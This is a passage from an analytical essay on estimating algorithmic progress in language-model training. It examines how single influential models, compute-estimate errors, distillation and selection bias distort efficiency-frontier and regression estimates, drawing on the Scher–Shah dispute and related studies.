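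The compute estimates add uncertainty. The 2026 data list 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 model, but only 7.2 × 10²³ for a LLaMA 3 model of the same size released three months earlier. Using the lower figure for both would reduce the LLaMA 3.1 slope from 4.0 to 3.5.

LLaMA 2's slope is also sensitive to individual models. Removing the 70-billion-parameter model lowers it to 3.6, below LLaMA 3.1's slope. The 34-billion model scores slightly lower than the 13-billion one despite using about 2.6 times as much compute. Only the original LLaMA's slope stays nearly the same whichever model is removed.

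The new slopes also suggest slower progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart in the index, so one unit is about 24 points. This conversion puts GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 within about a point of their 2026 scores. On the paper's scale, the new slopes are about 0.22, 0.23 and 0.17, and average 0.21 instead of 0.168.

If the trend in frontier models is the same as in the paper, the revised index gives a yearly gain of about 3 times instead of 6 or 7. Leaving out LLaMA 3.1 would lower it further, to about 2.5. This rough calculation suggests that revising the index can change the estimate more than removing the most suspicious family does. It isn't clear why the slopes are higher, since the benchmarks, scores and fitting method have all changed.

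The frontier trend may have changed too. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the average slope of 4.9, the extra 8 points correspond to a further fivefold increase in effective compute each year. But none of the three families contains reasoning models, so their slopes may not apply to the newer trend. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

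Their paper shows how the compute coefficient, k, enters forecasts. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies k by two other terms, one of which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper calls k the best-measured of the three terms and takes its value from Epoch AI's work. That value, about 6.5 points per unit of ln(compute), is higher than any of the three family slopes above.

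If k and the growth rate of efficiency come from the same fit, their product is k · (b/k) = b, so an error in k matters only through its effect on b. In the 2025 paper, b ranges from 0.26 to 0.40 across families, while the yearly efficiency gain ranges from 4-fold to 20-fold. The condition is therefore less sensitive to the choice of family than the efficiency gain is. But k does not cancel if a researcher takes it from one study and the efficiency gain from another.

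## How single models set efficiency-frontier trends

The perplexity and capability-index estimates both use the effect of compute on performance to convert a rise in scores into a reduction in compute. A third method compares only models that perform equally well, so it doesn't need this conversion. Among these models, log-compute falls by b/k per year, so the researcher can measure this ratio directly without estimating k separately.

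The researcher picks a score threshold and lists, in order of release, the models that reach it. The efficiency frontier for that threshold consists of the models that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then fits a straight line to the log of these models' training compute against release date, and its slope gives the rate of progress.

The drawback is that few models set records. The first model on a line is the first to reach the threshold, usually through a large training run, and the last is usually a small recent model. Because date is the line's only explanatory variable, the models at its two ends have the most leverage. If the models are evenly spaced in time, the first and last provide 80% of the information about the slope when there are five models and all of it when there are three.

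The method measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. This can be faster than progress at the capability frontier, partly because later developers can train on the first model's outputs. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year and points out that governments regulating by training compute would have to keep lowering their thresholds as training becomes more efficient. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in two years at the low end of that range, and under 3 × 10²¹ at the high end.

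### Twelve lines from 2023 to 2025

The upper end of that range comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. The main analysis uses only compute estimates rated "confident" or "likely" and sets score thresholds every five points from 5 to 65. Only one record-setting model reached 65, too few to fit a line, so the analysis has trend lines for the other twelve thresholds.

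The table gives slopes in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The last column shows the lowest and highest slopes that can result from removing any one model.

| Threshold | Period | Models on line | Weight | Slope | Yearly gain | Slope with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 7 | 5 | 1.20 | 16× | 0.96 to 1.35 |
| 10 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 3 | 5 | 1.85 | 70× | 0.06 to 7.01 |
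| 15 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 6 | 8 | 1.04 | 11× | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 20 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 8 | 9 | 0.93 | 9× | 0.89 to 1.52 |
| 25 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 7 | 9 | 2.32 | 210× | 1.70 to 2.50 |
| 30 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 5 | 8 | 1.22 | 17× | 1.13 to 1.41 |
| 35 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 5 | 8 | 1.41 | 26× | 1.33 to 3.98 |
| 40 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 6 | 8 | 1.22 | 16× | 0.93 to 4.22 |
| 45 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 6 | 8 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 3.52 to 5.32 |
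| 50 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 2× | Not calculated |
| 55 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2 | 0 | 1.05 | 11× | Not calculated |
| 60 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 6× | Not calculated |

Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving less to the lowest thresholds and none to the lines with only two models. The weighted mean slope is 1.76, which is a factor of 57 a year (rounded to 60 in the title) and a doubling time of 2 months. The median of all twelve slopes is 1.21, which is a factor of 16 a year and a doubling time of 3 months.

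The line for threshold 45 accounts for most of the gap between 57 and 16. It has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the weighted mean, which would be about 25 times a year without it. Its 30,000-fold yearly gain is projected from less than seven months, over which the fitted line falls about 325-fold.

Trend lines that cover a short period are also very sensitive to errors in compute. The two models at threshold 50 came out 36 days apart, and the second used about 7% less compute. If the second model's true compute were half the recorded figure, the yearly gain would be about 2,400-fold instead of 2-fold.

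The twelve lines are far from independent, because a model counts toward every threshold below its score. They have only six different start dates and six different end dates. OpenAI's GPT-4 is the first model on the four lines with the lowest thresholds. The lines for thresholds 30 to 50 all end on 10 September 2025, probably with the same small model.

GPT-4 is also a poor starting point for the lowest lines, because its score of 21.5 is well above thresholds 5 and 10. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3 and would have started the line for threshold 5, but it has no compute estimate. A line is too steep when its first model scores well above the threshold, because part of the later fall in compute reflects a lower score.

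### Removing one model from each line

Scher's leave-one-out check needs one more step than the same check on a regression. After removing a model, the check recalculates the frontier before fitting the new line, because the removed model may have kept others off the frontier. For example, a model that used slightly more compute than an earlier record-setter joins the frontier once that record-setter is removed.

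Threshold 10 is the most extreme case, and the published slopes and dates are enough to reconstruct its line. GPT-4 came first, on 15 March 2023. The second model dates from 18 July 2023, the day Meta released Llama 2, and used about 1/250 as much compute as GPT-4. The third dates from 23 April 2024 and used only about 10% less compute than the second.

| Models on the line | Slope | Yearly gain |
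|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.85 | 70× |
| Without GPT-4 | 0.06 | 1.2× |
| Without the April 2024 model | 7.01 | 10 million× |

Nearly all the fall in compute happened in the four months after GPT-4, and much of it presumably reflects GPT-4's higher score. The 70-fold gain is an average of this sudden drop and nine months with almost no change, and neither period looks like steady progress.

At thresholds 35 and 40, removing one model can raise the slope from under 1.5 to about 4. The likely reason is that xAI's Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute. Both lines start on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Without that first model, Grok 3 would start the lines four weeks later, and the slopes would be close to the 4.48 at threshold 45, where Grok 3 comes first. Grok 3's effect on the estimate therefore depends on whether a model that used less compute reached the threshold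 before it.

Scher was mainly concerned that outliers might exaggerate progress, so the lowest slopes matter most. Most of these remain high, and Scher concluded that outliers were not a main cause of the fast rates. The table supports this conclusion for single removals. Even if every line had its lowest slope, the weighted mean would still be 22 times a year. If every line had its highest, the mean would be about 1,100 times a year, so the data limit the rate much better from below than from above.

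This check treats each line separately, but removing GPT-4 from the dataset would change four lines at once. Another of Scher's analyses comes closer to testing that, because it uses only the "confident" compute estimates and its starting dates show that it includes neither GPT-4 nor Grok 3. Its weighted mean is 47 times a year and its median is 13. The headline results therefore don't depend on those two models alone, but threshold 45 still has a slope of 4.3, now fitted to three models released within two months.

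### The dispute over Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected in the comments on Scher's analysis that the results depended heavily on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The latter is the largest model in the family that gave a low compute coefficient in the capability-index study. Shah said that both models were widely seen as using a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models would then match them with less compute without being much more efficient than the best models available when those two came out. Shah suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

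Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B is on the frontier only at threshold 25 and isn't the most influential model there. Grok 3 has more influence, but the slope at threshold 45 is still 3.5 without it. Scher removed both models and repeated the whole analysis. The weighted mean fell from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude a year, or from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16 times a year.

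Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still considered this a significant change from two data points and suspected that Grok 3 alone caused it. The published figures support this. Removing Grok 3 lowers the slope at threshold 45 by 0.96. That slope has 8 of the 68 units of weight, so the weighted mean falls by 0.11, nearly all of the change.

Shah noticed another important model on the line for threshold 25, EXAONE 4.0 1.2B from the South Korean company LG, and had no explanation for its result. It scores higher than GPT-4 with only 1.2 billion parameters. The lines for thresholds 15, 20 and 25 all end on 15 July 2025, when LG released EXAONE 4.0, so this model probably sets the low end of all three. Removing Llama 3.1-405B leaves EXAONE in place. Measuring how much the line for threshold 25 depends on the models at its two ends would require removing both together, and Scher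 didn't report that result.

Shah preferred the median because outliers affect it less. That is true of Grok 3 but not of its successor, Grok 4. The main analysis leaves out Grok 4, whose compute estimate is less certain. When Scher admitted models with any compute estimate, Grok 4 became the first model at every threshold from 50 to 65:

| Threshold | Yearly gain, main analysis | Yearly gain, all compute estimates |
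|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2× | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 55 | 11× | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 60 | 6× | 1 × 10⁸ |
| 65 | No line | 2 × 10⁹ |

These rates are implausible, but the weighted mean falls only from 57 to 55 times a year because the top four thresholds have no weight. The median rises from 16 to 70 because three lines moved from below it to far above it, and threshold 65 adds a fourth. A median is robust to a few extreme slopes, but one model can create several of them when the thresholds overlap.

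Missing models can matter as much as those in the data. Scher noted that OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute. If so, a reliable estimate of o1's compute would have kept Grok 3 off the line and made the slope less steep. Shah usually expects such omissions to make progress look slower, so it's unclear which way the overall bias runs.

Small differences in score can also affect which models belong on a line. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9, which Artificial Analysis displayed as 50. Scher used the unrounded score, so the model counted at threshold 45 but not at 50. With the rounded score, it would have reached threshold 50 more than five months before the first model on that line.

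### Why errors in compute make progress look faster

Early versions of Scher's analysis gave much higher rates, such as 200 times a year, because a couple of models had compute figures in Epoch AI's database that Scher now believes were wrong. These included Alibaba's Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. Scher checked the models that most affected the lines and corrected some of the figures by hand.

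An efficiency frontier is especially sensitive to errors in compute figures because it selects the lowest ones. If a database lists a tenth of a model's true compute, that model may well set a record and pull down the end of the line, making it steeper. If the database lists ten times too much, the model usually just drops out. But the first model to reach a threshold stays on the line however much compute it used, so overestimating its compute raises the start of the line, which also makes it steeper.

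Random errors in compute estimates can create apparent progress even if the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose that ten models with the same score and the same true compute come out over a year, and that the errors in log10 compute are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, or about a factor of two. The first estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is on average 2.9 times too low. The lowest estimated compute for that score would therefore fall almost threefold in a year without any progress.

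Real differences in efficiency between developers have the same effect. If their models come out in random order, the record keeps falling as more efficient developers release theirs. Correcting the compute figures wouldn't remove this bias. A regression on all models doesn't have it in this form, because it doesn't keep only the lowest values.

The lowest estimated compute used to pass a threshold can fall quickly for reasons other than better algorithms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and passed the same threshold with a much lower compute estimate, but, as Scher acknowledged, algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude that week.

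### Fixed-capability buckets in the Rosetta Stone data

Ho and colleagues had already tried a similar method on their capability index to check the estimate of six times a year. Instead of thresholds, they used buckets 0.3 capability units wide, which have an upper limit as well as a lower one. They drew a line only if at least three models in a bucket successively lowered the compute record. The upper limit prevents a model like GPT-4 from starting the line for a much lower level of capability.

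| Capability bucket | Models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3× |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10× |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 10 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 8 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 9 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2× |

The median rate is the 10 times a year mentioned earlier, but neighbouring buckets can have very different rates. Moving the bucket from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 cuts the rate from 300 times a year to 10, although the two buckets share two-thirds of their range. True progress can't differ that much between such similar levels of capability, so the change must come from a few models entering or leaving the bucket.

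The width of the buckets adds another error. With the paper's average compute coefficient of 0.168 per unit of ln(compute), a bucket's width of 0.3 capability units corresponds to a factor of six in compute. If the first model is at the top of a bucket and the last is at the bottom, compute can fall sixfold without any progress. Narrower buckets would reduce this error but leave fewer models in each.

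They also estimated b directly by measuring how fast capability rose among models whose compute was within a factor of √2 of a given amount. The median is about 0.4 units a year, close to the 0.37 from their regression on compute and date, but the estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6. The rate is 1.6 at 10²³·⁰⁵ FLOP but 0.4 at 10²³·²⁵, which is only about 60% more compute. The two highest compute levels both give 1.2, from three models each.

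Grok 4 is also a cautionary example in this paper. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with around a fifth of the training compute. A line through the two models would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year. In its later survey, Epoch AI repeated this example alongside Scher's 30,000-fold result. It recommended focusing on the median across lines but acknowledged that such outliers reduce trust in the method.

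Ho and colleagues had put the buckets in an appendix, partly because they had so little data. Scher found this unconvincing, since their main estimate depended on only twelve models from three families. Shah answered that the main problem was how sensitive the results were to choices that shouldn't matter much. The table supports Shah on this point, because the two buckets with the most extreme rates contain nine and seven models, more than the 2.1 to 2.4 bucket, which gives a modest rate of 2.

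Scher and Shah disagreed less about the rate itself. Scher's overall estimate, after considering other studies, was a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Shah agreed that a factor of 3 per year was too low for catch-up progress, but thought the method exaggerated this progress because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Shah also argued that reasoning models perform better by using more compute when they answer, which isn't included in training compute.

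### Two forecasts for September 2026

To make their disagreement concrete, both forecast how little compute any model would need to score 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. Both forecasts used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the reference point. It came out on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9.

| | Central forecast | Fall in compute | 80% interval |
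|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 13× | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ |

Neither appears to have published a result, and the question no longer has an exact answer because Artificial Analysis changed the index. Version 4.0 replaced several benchmarks in January 2026, and the top models then scored 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis swapped and reweighted tests again in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and announced version 4.2 on 4 September, less than four weeks before the forecasts were due. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions may differ because of the tests as well as the models, so a score of 65 on a newer version doesn't settle the forecasts.

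Other scores give a partial answer. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as 144. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists the same score for a much smaller Alibaba model, released on 25 February 2026. The name indicates that this model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and training compute depends on the smaller number.

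Its close successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also seems to have overtaken DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the Intelligence Index. Design for Online lists scores of 43.5 for the Qwen model (*Qwen*, 2026) and 32.9 for the DeepSeek model (*DeepSeek*). On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* gives the Qwen model 32, while LLMBase lists 25.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The two secondary sites, Design for Online and LLMBase, don't state which version they used, but the Qwen model is well ahead in both comparisons.

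None of these pages gives the Qwen models' training compute. Scher estimated 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier model that also uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. If the February 2026 model used the same amount, the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had fallen about fivefold. That is a smaller fall than either central forecast, but it is within both 80% intervals. The true fall by September could be larger, since a model trained with even less compute may have reached the same level. To meet Scher's central forecast, a model with 3 billion active parameters could have trained on at most about 11 trillion tokens. The limit for Shah's forecast is about 17 trillion.

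A line through DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the February model would give a rate of almost 50 times a year, because the fivefold fall took only five months. If no cheaper model had matched them by the end of September, the fall over the full year would have been only fivefold.

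## Deciding whether an influential model should count

Refits show which models determine an estimate, but not whether those models should be included. High leverage is not a reason to remove a model, because a researcher who removed every off-trend model would have no estimate.

A researcher should exclude a model only if its data contain an error that nobody can correct or if it falls outside the question being studied. A surprising score is not enough. Small recent models that do well are evidence of progress in efficiency, so deleting them as outliers makes progress look slower, whatever its true rate. Ho and colleagues kept LLaMA 3.1 in the capability-index study because their suspicion came only from its result. A researcher should also write down the reason for an exclusion before seeing how the exclusion changes the estimate, and apply it to every model with the same defect.

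Most defects make a model look either more or less efficient than it was. The direction of the resulting bias depends on the model's release date and size. If a small recent model looks too efficient, recent methods look better than they were and the fit overestimates the rate of progress. The fit underestimates it when a large early model looks too efficient, because that makes early methods look too good.

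The table gives the estimated doubling time for the eight invented models when one compute figure is wrong and everything else is exact. The true doubling time is 7.2 months.

| Model with the wrong figure | Recorded at half its true compute | Recorded at twice its true compute |
|---|---|---|
| B, small and late | 6.2 months | 8.4 months |
| A, large and early | 8.4 months | 6.2 months |
| Latest on-trend model | 7.3 months | 7.0 months |

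### Is the compute figure right?

Many compute figures for leading models are outsiders' guesses, because developers tend to keep the real ones secret. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. He said most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took well under that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

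One outside estimate shows how such errors arise. The forum user Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov reconsidered after Anthropic's statement and now assumes about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, these changes reduce the estimate by a factor of four, from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two.

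A researcher can't use Anthropic's statement to correct individual entries, because it gives a ceiling for most models without naming them. Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded that ceiling. A researcher can refit with each doubtful figure at both ends of its plausible range, and report the estimate as uncertain if it changes a lot.

In a joint regression on date and compute, an error in one large recent model does little harm, as the last row of the table shows. The two-step method of the capability-index study is more exposed because it attributes to better methods all capability growth not accounted for by compute growth. Suppose the recorded compute was four times the true value for all its latest frontier models, but correct for those from two years earlier. The recorded growth in compute would be too high by ln(4)/2, or 0.69 a year. With a k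 of 0.168, this would make b too low by 0.12. The method would then give the published estimate of 6 times a year when the true gain was about 12 times a year.

Correcting a compute figure can also change which models are influential. A model that lies on the trend at its recorded compute may be far below the trend at its true compute, so the researcher needs to recalculate partial leverage after each correction.

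Figures in the same dataset may also cover different stages of training. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the 10²⁶ ceiling includes reinforcement learning. The rule of six operations leaves that stage out when applied to pretraining tokens.

### Is the score comparable?

Perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model splits it into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leaves better tokenizers out of its main totals for this reason. It cites an estimate that a bad tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, doubts that the figure applies to ordinary practice. It traces the figure to using an English-only tokenizer on multilingual text, which few developers would do.

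Scores on capability indices have a similar weakness. Kaplan published both pretraining losses and scores on Anthropic's internal capability index for several companies' models. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* points out that the companies measure loss on different text and that the index scores come from different test settings. The best remedy is to retest the influential models under one setup. Only the few with high partial leverage need this, so it takes much less work than retesting every model in the dataset.

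Contamination, where test questions or their answers get into the training data, raises a model's score. This makes progress look faster if the model is small and recent, and slower if it is large and early. Excluding the models that had trained on a benchmark's test set slightly shortened the perplexity study's estimated doubling time. We would expect it to lengthen if contaminated small recent models had been exaggerating progress, but the change is far too small to prove anything.

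If nobody can retest a model with a doubtful score, the researcher can estimate how wrong the score would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Did the model benefit from compute that nobody counted?

Training compute leaves out some of the computation behind a model's performance. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which uses extra compute on every question. In Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and score 130, 133 and 140.

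Some of these gains come from better training after the pretraining stage, which many people would count as algorithmic progress. But when a fit compares a recent reasoning model with an older model that answers immediately, the benefit of the extra compute at use time shows up as an effect of release date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The cleanest solution is to test every model with the same limit on reasoning. If that isn't possible, the researcher can fit reasoning and non-reasoning models separately.

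Distillation is a harder case, because the larger teacher model's uncounted compute can exceed all the compute recorded for the smaller student. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a teacher with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. A student with 8 billion parameters needs only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to train on them. Generating the text takes 17 times as much compute as training on it, not counting the compute that trained the teacher.

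The argument for excluding distilled models is that they don't show that better methods can replace compute, because someone had to train the teacher first. A developer building the most capable model in the world has no better model to learn from, so gains from distillation are weak evidence of how fast the frontier can advance. Most distilled models are also small and recent, which gives them high leverage and makes progress look faster.

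On the other hand, distillation is a real method that anyone with access to a good model can use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts it among improvements in data, along with text from paid experts, and argues that better data reduces the training compute needed for a given performance. If a government wants to know how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model, leaving out distilled models would overestimate the time. One teacher model can also be used to train many students, so adding all of its training compute to each student's total would count the same compute many times.

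Exclusion would also be incomplete, because a researcher can remove only the models whose developers admit to distillation. Undisclosed distillation may affect even leading models. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 partly learned from the larger Mythos 5.

Whether to include an influential model depends on what the estimate is meant to measure. Distilled models belong in an estimate of catch-up progress, but they belong in an estimate of frontier progress only if the researcher adds the compute that produced the teacher's outputs. Researchers who don't specify which kind of progress they are measuring should report the estimate with and without distilled models.

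### Did the developer balance model size and data?

A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes this choice as the core of scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute. The compute-optimal mix of model size and data gives the lowest loss for that compute. A model far from this mix looks inefficient for its compute, which makes progress look slower if the model is small and recent, and faster if it is large and early.

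We can estimate the size of the penalty from a formula by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), with N parameters and D tokens:

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives from it the compute that a well-balanced model would need for the same loss:

balanced compute ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (loss − 1.69)^6.5

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The formulas imply that a balanced model could have matched it with a third of the compute. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A balanced model would have needed half as much.

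These two models should be treated differently. Developers knowingly use extra compute to train small models on far more text than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Replacing the recorded compute figure with the balanced one removes a bias against recent methods. But early developers often didn't know the best mix of model size and data. Scaling laws from 2020 recommended too little data, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected them in 2022. That correction was algorithmic progress, so adjusting GPT-3's compute in the same way would remove some of the progress the fit is meant to measure.

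### When developers choose compute to suit their methods

A model can pass all these checks and still bias the estimate. The simple regression assumes that a model's compute is unrelated to how good its developer's methods are compared with other developers' methods that year. Whitfill argues on economic grounds that the two are likely related, because developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use.

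To see what follows, let ε be the advantage of a developer's methods over the average for that year, measured in factors of ten of compute. The true relation is then

score = a + k · [log10(compute) + ε] + b · year

The researcher can't observe ε. Suppose that among models with the same release date, those with ten times as much compute have methods that are better by s factors of ten on average. Suppose also that log-compute grows by g a year. Then ε is, on average, s times the model's distance above the compute trend. Substituting this into the equation shows what the regression will estimate:

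estimated k = k · (1 + s)

estimated b = b − k · s · g

estimated b/k = (b/k − s · g) / (1 + s)

Whitfill proves the equivalent result for a simplified version of the perplexity study's curve that includes only the amount of data. Whitfill assumes that datasets grow over time, that more data helps, that methods improve, and that s is above −1, which keeps the estimated benefit of data positive. Under these conditions, a positive s makes progress look too slow and a negative s makes it look too fast.

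With k = 1, b = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the bias is as follows.

| s | Estimated k | Estimated b | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 40× | 2.3 months |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 7.4× | 4.2 months |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.2× | 7.2 months |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.9× | 12.9 months |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.4× | 27 months |

Three of these rows are the same as in the first example, where only Model C's score could distinguish between them. Now C's score is correct, but its developer is unrepresentative. Because 0.6k + b is 1.1 in every row, models on the trend fit all the rows equally well. Collecting more models doesn't help, since the formulas already describe what happens in a very large sample.

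Whitfill argues that s could be positive or negative. Companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, which would make s positive. But a company with much better methods may not need to scale up to lead the market, which would make s negative. Whitfill gives the hypothetical example of Anthropic beating xAI with less data. This partly fits McCandlish's statement, reported by IT之家, that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data.

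Selection into the dataset could work in the same direction. If a model does unusually well for its size, researchers with a small budget are more likely to publish it, and others are more likely to test it.

To estimate the size of the bias, Whitfill simulated losses for the real dataset sizes and release dates in the perplexity study. In the simulations, the true growth in data efficiency was 45% a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues found. The unobserved quality of methods varied at random, with a standard deviation equal to half the average progress since the first year. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each level of correlation between quality and dataset size.

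| Correlation | Estimated growth in efficiency | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% a year | 50 months |
| 0 (true value) | 45% a year | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% a year | 9 months |

The doubling times are calculated by treating the percentages as continuous growth rates, as in the simulation. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously, because they depend on how much the quality of methods varies.

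The suggestion that progress might be nine times slower than estimated comes from a separate comparison. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while the first version of the perplexity study gave about 0.04. Dividing the same yearly rate by 0.37 instead of 0.04 produces the roughly ninefold difference. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

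Whitfill's own formulas support that caution. If selection explained the whole difference, 1 + s would be 0.04/0.37, so s would be −0.89. Selection that strong would also distort the date coefficient. Correcting both would change the estimated growth rate from about 0.9 a year to 0.10 − 0.89g, where g is now the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of dataset size. This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and the largest ones grew far faster than that. Selection could explain the whole gap only if methods got worse, so it probably explains only part of it.

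The capability-index study allows another rough check. Models in a family share a recipe, so selection between developers doesn't affect the slope within a family. The average k was 0.168 within families and about 0.12 in the joint regression, which implies an s of about −0.29. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, an s of that size would make a true 6-fold annual gain look like a gain of just over 20-fold, close to the study's two estimates. However, random errors in compute also lower k in the joint regression, and the family average is based on only twelve models.

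Selection bias does not justify excluding any particular off-trend model, because the estimate would still depend on other models whose developers also chose their compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

The regression's other doubtful assumption is that algorithmic progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training models instead of comparing published ones.

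In one set of experiments, its researchers started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced modern components with older ones. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
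| Normalising values before each layer instead of after | 1.87× |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gives 21.7 times, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Other papers estimate further gains of up to 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token), 3 times from better data and 1.6 times from tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76 times, compared with the perplexity study's estimate of 22,000.

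In a second set of experiments, the researchers looked for gains that depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters and fitted a power law to each. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers. A transformer with older components had an exponent of −0.089, so most of the difference came from the architecture itself. These exponents imply that the transformer's compute advantage almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

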